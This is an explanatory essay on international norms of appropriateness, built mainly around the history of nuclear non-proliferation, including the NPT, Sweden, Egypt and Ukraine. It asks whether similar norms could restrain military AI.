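# Norms of appropriateness in arms control and whether they can restrain military AI

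## What is a norm of appropriateness?

A norm of appropriateness is a shared expectation that actors of a given kind, such as responsible states, ought to act in a certain way. Scholars of international relations use the idea to explain, for example, why governments sometimes forgo a useful weapon. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, list efforts to prohibit the crossbow in medieval Europe, expanding bullets at the Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907, biological weapons in 1972, chemical weapons in 1993, land mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

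Some of these bans held much better than others, and scholars disagree about why. Some give weight to a sense of what a decent state does. Others think that deterrence, pressure from strong states or the weapon's poor military value explains most of the restraint. The same disagreement now appears in the debate on military AI, meaning software that helps armed forces find, choose or attack targets. The disagreement depends on what a norm is, how one forms, and what would count as evidence that it had changed anybody's behaviour.

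### Definition and neighbouring terms

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the usual definition of a norm, "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". "Identity" means that a norm applies to someone as a member of a category, such as a doctor, an officer, a liberal democracy or a party to a treaty. "Appropriate" adds a judgement, which Finnemore and Sikkink call "oughtness". That judgement belongs to a community, so a single government cannot settle by itself what is appropriate.

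"Appropriate" here means what a community believes is proper, and the community may be wrong. Slaveholders and many of their neighbours thought slavery proper, and Finnemore and Sikkink doubt that slavery could have existed without that belief. Ingvild Bode, a political scientist who studies AI weapons, gave the same example to Ruigrok for *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (2026). A norm can therefore permit a weapon as easily as forbid it. If a government believes that great powers own nuclear weapons, and that it leads a great power, it will tend to think it appropriate to have them.

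The terms "norm", "law", "regime" and "taboo" have related but different meanings. A law is a rule that states have accepted as binding through a recognised procedure. A norm can exist before anyone writes it into law. Governments can also sign a treaty and then think no worse of those who break it, in which case the law has hardly any norm behind it. A regime is the whole set of rules, institutions and procedures through which states govern one issue. The nuclear non-proliferation regime, for instance, includes a treaty, an inspectorate, export controls and several norms that sometimes conflict. A taboo is a prohibition so strong that people treat breaking it as unthinkable. People disagree about whether the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 counts as one.

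Habit is harder to separate from a norm. If every navy paints its ships grey and one switches to blue, the others will be surprised but not indignant, whereas breaking a norm draws blame. This test works less well when a norm becomes very strong. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that people take such a norm so much for granted that obeying it provokes no reaction, so an observer may be unable to tell it from a habit until somebody breaks it.

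### Two ways of deciding

March and Olsen (1998), in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, distinguish two ways people make decisions. People following the logic of consequences compare the expected benefits and drawbacks of each option, while those following the logic of appropriateness ask what someone in their position is supposed to do in that situation.

Imagine a government that could build a weapon it has renounced by treaty. It has the engineers and the material, and it has a hostile neighbour. Under the logic of consequences its advisers list the options (build in secret, build openly, stop just short of a finished weapon, leave the thing alone) and estimate what follows from each. In the simplest version of the secret option, let *B* be the security that a finished weapon would bring, *C* the loss if other governments discover the programme first, and *p*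 the chance that they do. The loss might include economic sanctions, an air strike, or a rival programme next door. Building then beats abstaining if

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pC*.

With *B* at 10 and *C* at 30, the government builds whenever the chance of discovery, *p*, is below one in four. The treaty affects this decision only by raising *p* through inspections and *C* through penalties. If the inspectors leave and *p* falls below one in four, the government builds, even though its values have not changed.

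Under the logic of appropriateness, the cabinet instead asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of state it governs, and what such a state does. It might answer that the country has renounced this weapon, keeps its treaties and expects others to keep theirs, and therefore does not build it. The ministers also have a duty to protect their citizens, and one of them may argue that this duty comes first. But they would still be weighing obligations against each other without considering the chance of getting caught, so their decision would be the same even if *p* fell to zero.

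March and Olsen think that any particular action probably contains elements of both logics, and they collect four accounts of how the two might fit together. In the first, people follow whichever logic is clearer, so they calculate when the consequences are plain and the rules vague, and follow the rules when the reverse is true. In the second, one logic sets the limits of a decision and the other settles the details. In the third, governments enter an arrangement for advantage but, as they gain experience of it, gradually come to follow its rules without recalculating the benefits. The fourth treats one logic as a version of the other. Rules can be seen as a substitute for calculation that takes less effort, or calculation can be seen as the rule that goes with certain roles, such as finance minister.

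The account about time is the most hopeful for arms control, since it does not require anybody to begin with good intentions. The account in which people follow whichever logic is clearer is more awkward for new weapons. When nobody can yet estimate a weapon's military value, people should be more open to following a rule, but only if the rule is clear enough to follow, and new weapons tend to arrive before such a rule exists.

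### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle in which a norm emerges, reaches a tipping point, cascades through states, and may eventually become internalised.

A norm starts with norm entrepreneurs, people or groups who work to persuade others to adopt it. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Commanders of the time regarded captured surgeons and their supplies as spoils, so Dunant's circle had to convince them that sparing medical staff was compatible with winning wars. Entrepreneurs can rarely coerce a strong state, so a lot depends on how they frame an issue. Campaigners against the cutting of girls' genitals won little support while they called it "female circumcision", because many societies think well of male circumcision. They won much more once they called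 it mutilation and presented it as violence against women. An older prohibition on poison similarly strengthened the ban on chemical weapons. Finnemore and Sikkink add that most norms, though not women's suffrage, also need written international rules before they can spread far, because the rules establish what counts as a breach and how others should respond.

A norm reaches its tipping point when a critical mass of states has adopted it. Between the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 and 1930, twenty states, about a third of those then in existence, gave women the vote, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Sixty states, again about a third, supported a ban on land mines by May 1997, and Finnemore and Sikkink count 124 supporting the treaty by that December. From such cases they suggest that norms rarely tip before one-third of states have adopted them. They call this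 a tentative hypothesis and concede that nobody has a good theory of why tipping happens, so the one-third figure is best read as a pattern in a few successful cases.

It also matters which states sign up. A critical state, in their sense, is one without which the purpose of the norm would fail. France and Britain were critical to banning land mines because they made them, unlike countries that neither made nor used them. Their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 probably helped set off the cascade. Not every critical state had to agree, since the United States refused to join and the norm spread anyway. Autonomous weapons are a harder case for the one-third threshold. In November 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, counted about half the world's states in favour of binding rules. Yet Jurist's *UN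 arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on treaty negotiations to American and Russian opposition.

During a cascade, governments adopt the norm even where no movement at home demands it. Other states, international organisations and campaigners praise governments that conform and criticise those that do not, sometimes adding material rewards and penalties. Finnemore and Sikkink name three motives for yielding to this pressure: legitimacy, the wish to belong and the wish for esteem. A government with a reputation as a rogue loses trust abroad, and it may also lose standing at home, because citizens judge their rulers partly by what foreigners think of them. The wish for esteem includes leaders' wish to think well of themselves. The evidence for the last two motives comes mostly from the psychology of individuals, and Finnemore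 and Sikkink admit that it is difficult to apply to states.

Internalisation is the stage at which people follow a norm without deliberating, because breaking it hardly occurs to them. Few people now argue about whether medical staff should have immunity in war, for example. Professional training and repetition contribute much to this. But plenty of campaigns never get this far. Many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, but the temperance norm never reached a tipping point. Margaret Keck and Sikkink have proposed that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm and when the chain from cause to harm is short. Land mines fit that description, though chemical weapons fit it less well. Richard Price, who studied the prohibition of chemical weapons, argued that they are no more terrible than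 other weapons that nobody banned.

### Dispute as a normal condition

In the life-cycle model, argument over a norm happens mainly at the beginning. Once the norm passes its tipping point, its meaning seems settled, and open dispute looks like a sign that the norm is weakening. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) traces this view to the early research, when scholars were trying to convince a sceptical discipline that norms mattered and so had reason to look for stable ones.

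Antje Wiener has developed the main alternative. In a 2007 essay, she argued that norms have a dual quality. They are stable for periods and structure what people do, but they always remain open to change because people remake them in using them. Governments may agree that armies must spare civilians and still mean different things by it, since their lawyers, officers and diplomats come from different traditions. In her summary of *A Theory of Contestation*, Wiener (2017) separates two forms of contestation, or open dispute over a norm. Reactive contestation is plain objection, including refusal to implement, while proactive contestation is critical engagement with what the norm means and how to carry it out. She holds that norms need regular contestation to work, and that the people a norm governs should have access to it. This is partly a claim about legitimacy, since she doubts that people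 will be loyal to a rule they have had no chance to argue over.

Her theory leaves open how much dispute a norm can withstand. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that the type of dispute matters more than the amount. Two governments that disagree about whether the chemical weapons ban covers a particular incapacitating gas are disputing its application. Both accept the ban, and their dispute may make it more precise. A government that calls the ban itself misguided is disputing its validity, and if others come to agree, breaches multiply and people stop calling them breaches. The working paper compares two cases. Arguments about the responsibility to protect, the idea that outsiders should act when a state fails to shield its people from atrocities, were mostly about application and tended to strengthen the principle. The dispute over the ban on commercial whaling began with application, moved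 on to whether there should be a ban at all, and weakened the norm.

*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) later tested the idea on six cases: those two norms, the prohibition of torture, the duty to prosecute international crimes, and the historical cases of privateering and the transatlantic slave trade. Norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked their validity, meaning their core claims, and to stay robust when the dispute was about application, provided that it did not become permanent. In the modern cases, challengers moved towards attacking validity because they felt that international institutions were procedurally unfair. In the historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered. Six cases are not many, and none of them is a ban on a weapon. The proviso about permanence is also important, because a government can escape a rule without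 denouncing it. It can keep praising the rule while interpreting it so loosely that nothing it does counts as a violation, a tactic that Sweijs and Romansky also describe.

Bode's research shows that norms can also form without public debate, through the routines by which armed forces test and use their weapons.

### What would show that a norm is at work

A state that obeys a norm may only be serving its interest. If the imaginary government above does not build its weapon, it may never have seriously considered doing so, or it may have calculated that the risk of discovery was too high. These two cases look the same from outside. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore insist on measuring a norm separately from the conduct it is supposed to explain. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because compliance is both the evidence for the norm and the behavior the norm is meant to explain. They say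 that all evidence for norms is indirect, but that this is equally true of evidence for interests and threats.

The best evidence of a norm of appropriateness is a government's decision not to take an advantage that was available to it. A historian has to show that the advantage was real, that the people in charge saw it, and that fear of retaliation does not explain their restraint. These conditions are rarely all met. If generals left a weapon unused because they thought it was useless, their decision is not evidence of a norm. The strongest norms are also the hardest to document, because officials who have fully internalised a norm will not have written memoranda about the options they passed up.

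Concealment is easier to find. A government that hides a weapons programme apparently expects others to object, which is some evidence that a norm exists among them but little evidence of what the government itself believes. Armies also hide things for ordinary military reasons, such as making a programme harder to bomb.

A state's excuses can show that it recognises a norm. When the United States explained at length why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, Finnemore and Sikkink took the explanation as proof that it recognised the emerging norm, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. That inference is reasonable, but the United States kept the mines, so the episode is evidence that the norm existed and, if anything, evidence against its power over that decision. Sweijs and Romansky use the term "norm signalling" for states that profess a norm to gain reputation or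 a place in negotiations without changing their behaviour.

Observers can judge whether an expectation is still shared by how others react when it is violated. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann count a norm as stable while those it applies to still call violations by that name and compliance stays fairly high. If the United States violates the prohibition on torture, defends the violation as an exception and meets with protest, the prohibition may even become stronger. But much depends on who protests. A government gives up nothing by condemning a rival, and such condemnation is often just propaganda. When a government condemns an ally, or gives up trade to punish a violation that did it no harm, the reaction is harder to explain as convenience.

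None of these signs is conclusive alone. Stronger evidence would come from what officials said to each other when they did not expect publicity, and from comparing their conduct before and after the material penalties changed. If restraint disappears as soon as *p* or *C* in the formula falls, officials were probably following the logic of consequences, but if it persists, they probably had another reason for it.

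Even then, a theorist can add shame or lost esteem to *C* and say that states still act only from interest. Finnemore and Sikkink accept that following a norm is often self-interested in this wide sense. But widening "interest" this way abandons the original claim that material gains and losses suffice to explain what states do.

### The objection from power

Realists, who explain world politics chiefly by power and security, object that even if norms do guide conduct, strong states decide which norms exist. Better evidence of compliance would not answer this objection. In March and Olsen's summary of the realist position, international institutions reflect the interests of powerful states and appear mainly when a dominant power, or a stable coalition of such powers, finds them useful. On this view, a ban on a weapon is likely to last if strong states don't need the weapon, or if the weapon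 would help weak states against them. Other governments may also copy a powerful state's norms without being pressed to. Sweijs and Romansky quote Ann Florini's remark that norms held by powerful actors have "many more opportunities to reproduce".

Constructivists, who hold that shared ideas and identities shape what states want, reply with counter-examples. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first countries to give women the vote, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later. A private citizen started the campaign that led to the Geneva Convention. The land mine ban went ahead although the United States refused to join. Constructivists also argue that a government's power does not determine what it uses that power for, and that its idea of its own interest depends partly on what sort of state it takes itself to be.

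The examples show that a norm can arise and spread without the strongest state's support, but they are much weaker evidence that such a norm binds that state. Giving women the vote put no country's security at risk, and the United States stayed outside the land mine treaty and kept its mines in Korea. March and Olsen cite a suggestion by Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast that narrows the gap between the two schools: ideas matter more when the possible agreements differ little in who gains from them and when the parties are not too unequal in power. By that standard, it would be hard for a norm to restrain a weapon expected to give one side a decisive lead.

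### Terms from weapons policy

Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type, testing, deployment or use of weapons, usually among states that keep some of them. The standard example is the American and Soviet ceilings on nuclear arms. Non-proliferation means preventing those who do not have a weapon from acquiring it or the means to make it. The main treaty for nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

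An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An AI decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions to a human, who formally decides. But Bode told Ruigrok that this person sometimes has as little as ten seconds to approve a target.

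## How did going without nuclear weapons become the expected conduct?

In the early 1960s American officials expected nuclear weapons to spread to many countries. In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, sent President Kennedy a secret memorandum naming eight countries that would probably be able to make them within ten years: Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. Four states already had the weapons, and McNamara expected costs to fall and more countries to become able to make them later. Scheinman (2021), in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, mentions other predictions from that decade that there would be 20 or 25 nuclear states.

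Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Of McNamara's eight, only China, India and Israel built them. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the restraint, because McNamara was listing countries that could build a bomb, and some of them may never have wanted one. But more than thirty states have explored the option, so lack of interest can't be the whole explanation.

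### Why states build the bomb

Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, sets out three models that scholars still use.

In the security model, a state builds nuclear weapons when it faces a military threat, above all a nuclear-armed rival, that it cannot meet in another way. The Soviet Union responded to the American bomb, China to American threats and then to a break with its Soviet protector, India to China, and Pakistan to India. On this view, norms are not needed to explain restraint. A government abstains because it has no serious enemy, its enemy has weakened, or a nuclear ally has promised to protect it.

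In the domestic politics model, the weapon serves people inside the state, such as scientists who want money and prestige or politicians who want votes. Sagan's main example is India. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, India neither started a crash programme nor made a consistent effort to obtain a nuclear guarantee, and its officials argued for years. Indira Gandhi approved the test of May 1974 after consulting a few advisers and nuclear scientists. The defence minister reportedly learned of the final decision ten days before the explosion, and nobody asked the armed forces how the weapon would affect their war plans. Support for Gandhi, which had been at a record low, rose by a third in the following month. Sagan admits there is no firm evidence of her motive, but a decision made this way does not look like a considered response to a foreign threat.

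In the norms model, building or renouncing nuclear weapons expresses what kind of state a government believes it leads. Sagan compares the weapons with national airlines, which some small and poor countries maintain because their leaders think a modern state has one. France is his example of a norm that favoured the bomb. Charles de Gaulle told President Eisenhower in 1959 that a France without world responsibility would be unworthy of itself, and gave this as a reason for acquiring atomic arms. Pierre Mendès France's government had begun secret weapons research in December 1954, and the defence ministry provided money for a prototype in May 1955. Both steps came before the Suez crisis of 1956, when American and Soviet pressure forced France to withdraw from Egypt. The usual explanation for the French bomb is that France lost faith in American protection, especially after that crisis. But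 Britain already had the bomb and had to withdraw too, and West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland all faced the Soviet Union and did not build nuclear weapons.

The comparison with France's neighbours is imperfect, because West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory and had a large American army stationed there. Still, the dates don't fit well with the Suez explanation, and de Gaulle's remarks show that a leader could then speak openly of the bomb as something a great power ought to have.

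Sagan complains that defenders of the security model tend to start from a decision and work backwards until they find a threat that "must" have caused it. Those who prefer norms can make the same mistake, since leaders talk about national dignity whatever they decide. South Africa's disarmament can be explained in two ways, neither of which requires a norm against nuclear weapons. President F. W. de Klerk said that his country had built six bombs because of Soviet and Cuban forces in the region and gave them up when that danger passed. Yet preliminary research began in 1971 on the authority of the minister of mines, well before Cuban troops arrived in Angola. De Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the bombs in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell, and his officials burned the programme's records before anyone outside knew of it. Sagan infers that they feared leaving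 the weapons to a government led by the African National Congress.

### What the treaty did

Washington and Moscow were discussing the spread of nuclear weapons well before they had a treaty. In November 1962, a month after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy authorised talks with the Soviet government on "non-diffusion", as officials then called it (Bundy, 1962, *Memorandum for the Secretary of State*). One obstacle was an American plan to share nuclear weapons with European allies, including West Germany. China's nuclear test in 1964 alarmed the Johnson administration, which turned from that plan to a global treaty. *Working with the Adversary* (CNA, 2023), a set of case studies of American and Soviet cooperation, dates the agreement on nuclear sharing to 1964 to 1966. The two governments then drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) between themselves. It opened for signature in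 July 1968 and came into force in 1970.

The treaty recognises two kinds of member. Nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state and promises not to make or receive nuclear weapons. Because the qualifying date has passed, a country can't move from one category to the other, however powerful or technically capable it becomes. A government that wanted the bomb in 1960 could hope to join a small group of leading states, as France did that year. After 1970, it would have had to stay outside the treaty, leave it or cheat.

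In return for their promise, the non-nuclear states gained recognition of their right to peaceful nuclear technology (Article IV) and a commitment from all members to negotiate "in good faith" towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament (Article VI). The early American and Soviet drafts contained nothing on disarmament, and Scheinman notes that the non-nuclear states later insisted on adding it. The treaty also requires non-nuclear states to accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that none of their nuclear material goes into weapons. Members meet about every five years, most recently in 2026, to review how well they are carrying out the treaty. They may withdraw at three months' notice if they judge that their supreme interests require it. In 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely.

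A government could accept all this for purely self-interested reasons. It might like to be the only country in its region with nuclear weapons, but prefer that no country there has them if the alternative is an arms race. Safeguards make this restraint less risky because they give warning if a neighbour cheats. Or the government might want civilian nuclear technology. In 1978 Indonesia's minister for research told parliament that it should ratify the treaty because doing so would help the country obtain nuclear technology. Membership alone is therefore poor evidence of a norm.

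But the treaty also made it much easier to say what a respectable state does about nuclear weapons. It gave governments a common definition of a breach and a regular occasion to answer for their conduct. Sagan adds that it created a network of campaign groups, and officials in foreign and defence ministries whose careers depended on the treaty. He argues that states had gained prestige in the 1960s by joining "the nuclear club", but that because of these changes they gained it in the 1990s by being among the nations that adhered to the treaty.

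### How the norm worked inside countries

If Sagan is right about this change, the treaty should have given people who opposed a national bomb something new to use in domestic arguments. In *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), Rublee looked for such effects in Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany. She distinguishes persuasion, in which leaders change what they want, from social conformity, in which they want the same things but seek approval or fear disapproval, and from identification, the habit or wish to follow another actor they regard as important. Only persuasion clearly fits the logic of appropriateness. A government that conforms to avoid disapproval is still weighing consequences, although they are social ones.

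Rublee found that conservatives and some officers in the democracies often presented nuclear weapons as the next step for any advanced military, and peace groups answered that such weapons did not suit their country. Because of the international norm, peace groups could add that most of the world agreed with them. They could also say that the bomb's supporters would make the country look aggressive and set it against world opinion.

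Sweden had a serious nuclear weapons programme, which many Swedes supported for a time. The historian Thomas Jonter argues that as Swedish politicians committed themselves to international disarmament, they found it harder to defend a bomb of their own as legitimate. According to the political scientist Ursula Jasper, the Swiss came to see their neutrality as humanitarian service rather than armed resistance, and the emerging norm helped to settle their decision against nuclear weapons. Neither country had a formal American guarantee, which makes them better evidence for a norm than Japan or West Germany. But much of the Swedish debate took place before the treaty of 1968, so the treaty cannot have caused the change of mind. At most, the early campaign for the treaty did, along with the Irish resolution at the United Nations in 1961 and the partial test ban of 1963.

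Egypt is harder to explain with the security model. It fought Israel in 1967 and 1973, it had reason to believe that Israel had the bomb, and no nuclear power had promised to protect it as the United States protected Japan. Yet it ratified the treaty in 1981. Rublee argues that export controls and economic sanctions slowed the Egyptian and Libyan programmes, but that both countries' leaders eventually accepted the outside world's view that having nuclear weapons was inappropriate, and also decided that they cost too much. In her account, the leaders had changed their minds about what makes a state successful. The difficulty is that a ruler who thought the weapons too expensive would presumably have given them up for that reason alone. Libya is even weaker evidence for her argument, since its government pursued nuclear weapons for years while it belonged to the treaty and abandoned them only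 in 2003, after long isolation.

### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, more than 4,000 nuclear weapons, the third-largest arsenal in the world, remained in Ukraine, although Moscow kept operational control of the missiles and bombs. By June 1996 all the weapons were gone from Ukraine.

Ukraine began renouncing nuclear weapons before it became independent. On 16 July 1990, its parliament voted 355 to 4 for a declaration of sovereignty that included a promise not to receive, make or acquire them. A Wilson Center history attributes the promise to the memory of the 1986 Chernobyl reactor disaster and the wish to break military ties with Moscow. Soviet commanders would stay in the country as long as Soviet nuclear forces did. According to the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*, Ukraine also tried to join the NPT as a non-nuclear state in 1990, partly to remind the world that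 it existed, but Moscow blocked the attempt. Parliament repeated the promise in October 1991, when the country needed diplomatic recognition.

After independence, many Ukrainians had second thoughts about giving up nuclear weapons. In March 1992 President Leonid Kravchuk halted the transfer of short-range weapons to Russia, though the Russian military finished moving them by May. Public support for keeping nuclear weapons rose from 18 per cent in May 1992 to 36 per cent in March 1993 and as much as 45 per cent that summer. Politicians began to say that Ukraine owned the weapons as one of the Soviet Union's heirs, just as it owned the tanks and factories on its territory. Some Western realists urged Ukraine to keep them as protection against Russia.

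Budjeryn (2022) argues in *Proliferation and Succession* that Ukraine's leaders mostly wanted recognition that the weapons were theirs to give up, along with compensation and promises of security, and were not trying to keep a working nuclear deterrent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had no category for a state that owned nuclear weapons temporarily and meant to dispose of them. Because Ukraine had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967, it could only be a non-nuclear state or an anomaly. The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb* identifies these categories as the main obstacle to Ukraine's claim. The United States and Russia could present their own demands as a defence of the treaty, which was due for renewal in 1995.

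American and other Western officials pressured Kyiv by telling it that keeping its nuclear weapons would have severe economic consequences and that giving them up would bring aid. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to transfer the warheads in return for compensation, and in November its parliament voted overwhelmingly to join the NPT. In December the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect Ukraine's "independence and sovereignty and the existing borders" and to refrain from the threat or use of force (quoted in Arms Control Today's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, 2022).

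Budjeryn does not deny that the policies of two great powers influenced Ukraine's decision, but she points out that Belarus also inherited Soviet weapons and needed no coercion to give them up. Sagan tries to separate the norm from the pressure by imagining the same negotiations without the treaty. Keeping the weapons would then have put Ukraine in the company of France and China, instead of Iraq and North Korea as in 1993. Western governments would have found it harder to maintain a joint threat of economic penalties. Ukrainians might also have seen American money for dismantling the weapons as a foreign power buying their arsenal, rather than as help with keeping a promise. Nobody can test this counterfactual, but it describes specific ways in which the norm could have changed both the consequences of keeping the weapons and the political difficulty of giving them up.

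Russia broke its promises to Ukraine when it seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Governments now deciding whether to rely on such promises will know this. NTI's *Risky Business* warns that the invasion may lead other vulnerable countries to want nuclear weapons.

### Protection, pressure, trade and collusion

The main rival to Rublee's explanation is American power. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter 2023) attributes much of the slow spread of nuclear weapons to the alliances, economic sanctions, threats and bargains that Washington used to change what other governments stood to gain. Japan signed the NPT in 1970 but ratified it only in 1976, after the Ford administration had reaffirmed its promise to defend the country against nuclear and conventional attack. South Korea ratified in 1975, when Washington said it would otherwise cancel economic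 and nuclear contracts. The timing of both ratifications can be explained without a norm.

Anderson and colleagues also count Sweden among the countries that the United States talked or pushed out of a nuclear programme. Both schools therefore claim the same case, and they disagree about how much weight to give conversations with American officials versus arguments inside Swedish parties. Anderson and colleagues still give norms some role. They list American legitimacy, along with military power and domestic consensus, as one reason the policy worked, since other governments ask for less in return for restraint when they think the order is fair.

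The political scientist Etel Solingen argues that governing coalitions which depend on foreign trade and investment tend to give up nuclear programmes, because such programmes waste money and frighten investors. Coalitions that rely on protected industries, the military and state spending have less to lose. Argentina and Brazil fit her account well. Both moved from military to civilian rule during the 1980s, and governments with support from banks and exporters brought their nuclear agencies under control. The two countries jointly renounced nuclear weapons in 1990, although neither belonged to the NPT. On the security model, Argentina should instead have wanted a bomb more after losing the Falklands War to a nuclear power in 1982. Solingen's explanation is that governments act for economic gain, but norms could still play a part, since investors might react badly to a nuclear programme partly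 because the treaty has made it disreputable.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain the regime itself, and not just individual decisions, as collusion between the superpowers. Suppose, for illustration, that each superpower gains 2 when one of its own allies gets nuclear weapons and loses 5 when one of its rival's allies does. If both let an ally arm, each ends up 3 worse off than if neither had. But each would do best if only its own ally armed, so they need an agreement and a way to check it. A treaty with inspectors provides both, and the rest of the world then has to live with it. A Brazilian diplomat who took part in the talks recalled that the Americans and Soviets arrived with a joint draft and clearly meant to push it through.

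This account explains very well why two enemies cooperated in the middle of the Cold War, but less well why Ireland, which had no nuclear ally to restrain, had proposed such an agreement in 1961, or why the final text included a disarmament clause that neither superpower had put in its draft. People may also come to believe in a rule that began in self-interest. Sagan accepts that the norm needed the support of the strongest states to arise, but argues that it later constrained them too. In January 1995 the Clinton administration gave up its demand for an automatic right to leave the planned nuclear test ban after ten years. Pentagon officials wanted to keep that right, but others feared that non-nuclear states would consider it illegitimate and refuse to extend the NPT.

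Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, compares several cases and concludes that norms and domestic politics both matter, but that security considerations shape them, so neither can replace the security model. He warns Washington not to count on norms or democratic institutions to stop an ally that faces a growing nuclear threat from acquiring nuclear weapons. The warning is reasonable for South Korea but harder to apply to Ukraine, where the perceived threat from Russia and public support for nuclear weapons grew together and the government disarmed anyway.

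### Can statistics settle it?

Researchers doing case studies can choose cases that suit their argument, so some scholars have looked for a statistical relationship between NPT membership and the pursuit of nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 of these quantitative studies in 2016. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, 6 associated membership with less proliferation, and the other 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship.

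The treaty's effect is hard to measure, chiefly because states choose whether to join. Suppose 20 of 100 states want the bomb. Seventy of the 80 uninterested states join the treaty, as do 5 of the interested ones. Even if the treaty changes nobody's behaviour, only 5 of its 75 members (about 7 per cent) will pursue the weapon, compared with 15 of the 25 outsiders (60 per cent). Simply comparing the two groups would make the treaty's effect look huge. The United States also pushed hardest for membership where it suspected an interest in the bomb, as with South Korea, which biases the comparison in the other direction.

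Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for self-selection by estimating governments' underlying preferences about treaty commitments. They could then compare states that had ratified the NPT with states that had not but were similarly inclined to join. The states that had ratified were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* summarises the two mechanisms they suggest: the regime gives governments better information about each other, which makes cheating riskier, and membership changes domestic politics.

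That is better evidence than a raw correlation, but its strength depends on how well a government's general preference about treaties indicates whether it privately wants nuclear weapons. A government might like treaties and still want a bomb. CSIS raises the more basic doubt that the treaty's effect may be impossible to identify statistically. Very few states have ever pursued nuclear weapons, and nearly every state is now a member, which leaves few cases to compare. The treaty may also affect countries that never joined, for example by making suppliers more careful about whom they sell to. Even a perfect estimate would combine the effects of the norm, the inspections and the fear of penalties, so it would show that the treaty works without showing that anybody thinks nuclear weapons are improper.

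### What is left for the norm to explain

Security concerns mostly explain why some countries built nuclear weapons after 1970. Scheinman thinks that prestige and domestic legitimacy played some part in India, Pakistan and North Korea, but that no case can be explained without a security motive. American protection and pressure largely explain why Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did not build the bomb. The evidence for the norm's influence is strongest in Sweden and Switzerland, which had the means to build nuclear weapons and no formal protector, and in Ukraine, where the norm determined which options a government could defend in public. These cases are too few to show that most governments would build nuclear weapons if the norm disappeared, or that protection and threats would have produced the same result without it.

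The norm and the material incentives reinforced each other. Economic sanctions are easier to organise when everyone can see that a rule has been broken, and a security guarantee is easier to accept in place of the bomb when going without one is respectable. It is therefore hard to say how much restraint would survive if the incentives weakened, but the next few decades may provide a test. Anderson and colleagues argue that American leverage is already declining. In April 2023 Washington had to offer South Korea closer nuclear consultation and more visible deployments in exchange for a renewed promise to stay non-nuclear. If other allies start nuclear programmes as American protection becomes less credible, that protection was probably the main reason for their restraint. If they hold back even though it leaves them less secure, Rublee's account will look much stronger.

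### The unequal bargain

Under the NPT, most members permanently give up a weapon that five of them may keep for an unspecified time. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* recalls that Argentina called this "the disarmament of the disarmed" in the early debates. India never joined, and its diplomats spoke of nuclear apartheid. Article VI was supposed to make the inequality temporary. Most non-nuclear members read it as a duty to achieve disarmament, and the International Court of Justice supported them in a 1996 advisory opinion. The nuclear powers tend to read it as an aspiration and point to the large cuts that the United States and Russia have made since the Cold War, but all five have been modernising their forces.

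Some American officials expected this resentment to weaken the norm. In 1965 the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which President Johnson had appointed, advised him that other states were unlikely to abstain indefinitely if the superpowers continued their arms race. That prediction has not come true so far. Iran and North Korea accelerated their programmes in the 1990s and 2000s, while the two largest arsenals were shrinking, and Scheinman concludes that the evidence linking disarmament to particular decisions about the bomb is thin.

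The effect on the rest of the regime is easier to find. Since 1997 the IAEA has offered an inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors much wider access. Brazil, Egypt and some other states have refused it, and many non-nuclear governments say they will take on no further duties until the nuclear powers carry out theirs. Several studies of the Obama administration's 2010 nuclear policy found that American steps towards disarmament made other governments more willing to support stronger rules, which suggests that the complaint is not only a pretext for keeping their own options open.

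The United States has also made exceptions to the rules for its friends. In 2008 it persuaded the main nuclear exporters to let India buy uranium, although India had tested nuclear weapons and still refused to join the NPT. The Bush administration argued that India had a good government and that proliferation was dangerous chiefly when bad governments got the weapons. A state that had kept its promise since 1970 to go without nuclear weapons might reasonably question what it had gained by doing so.

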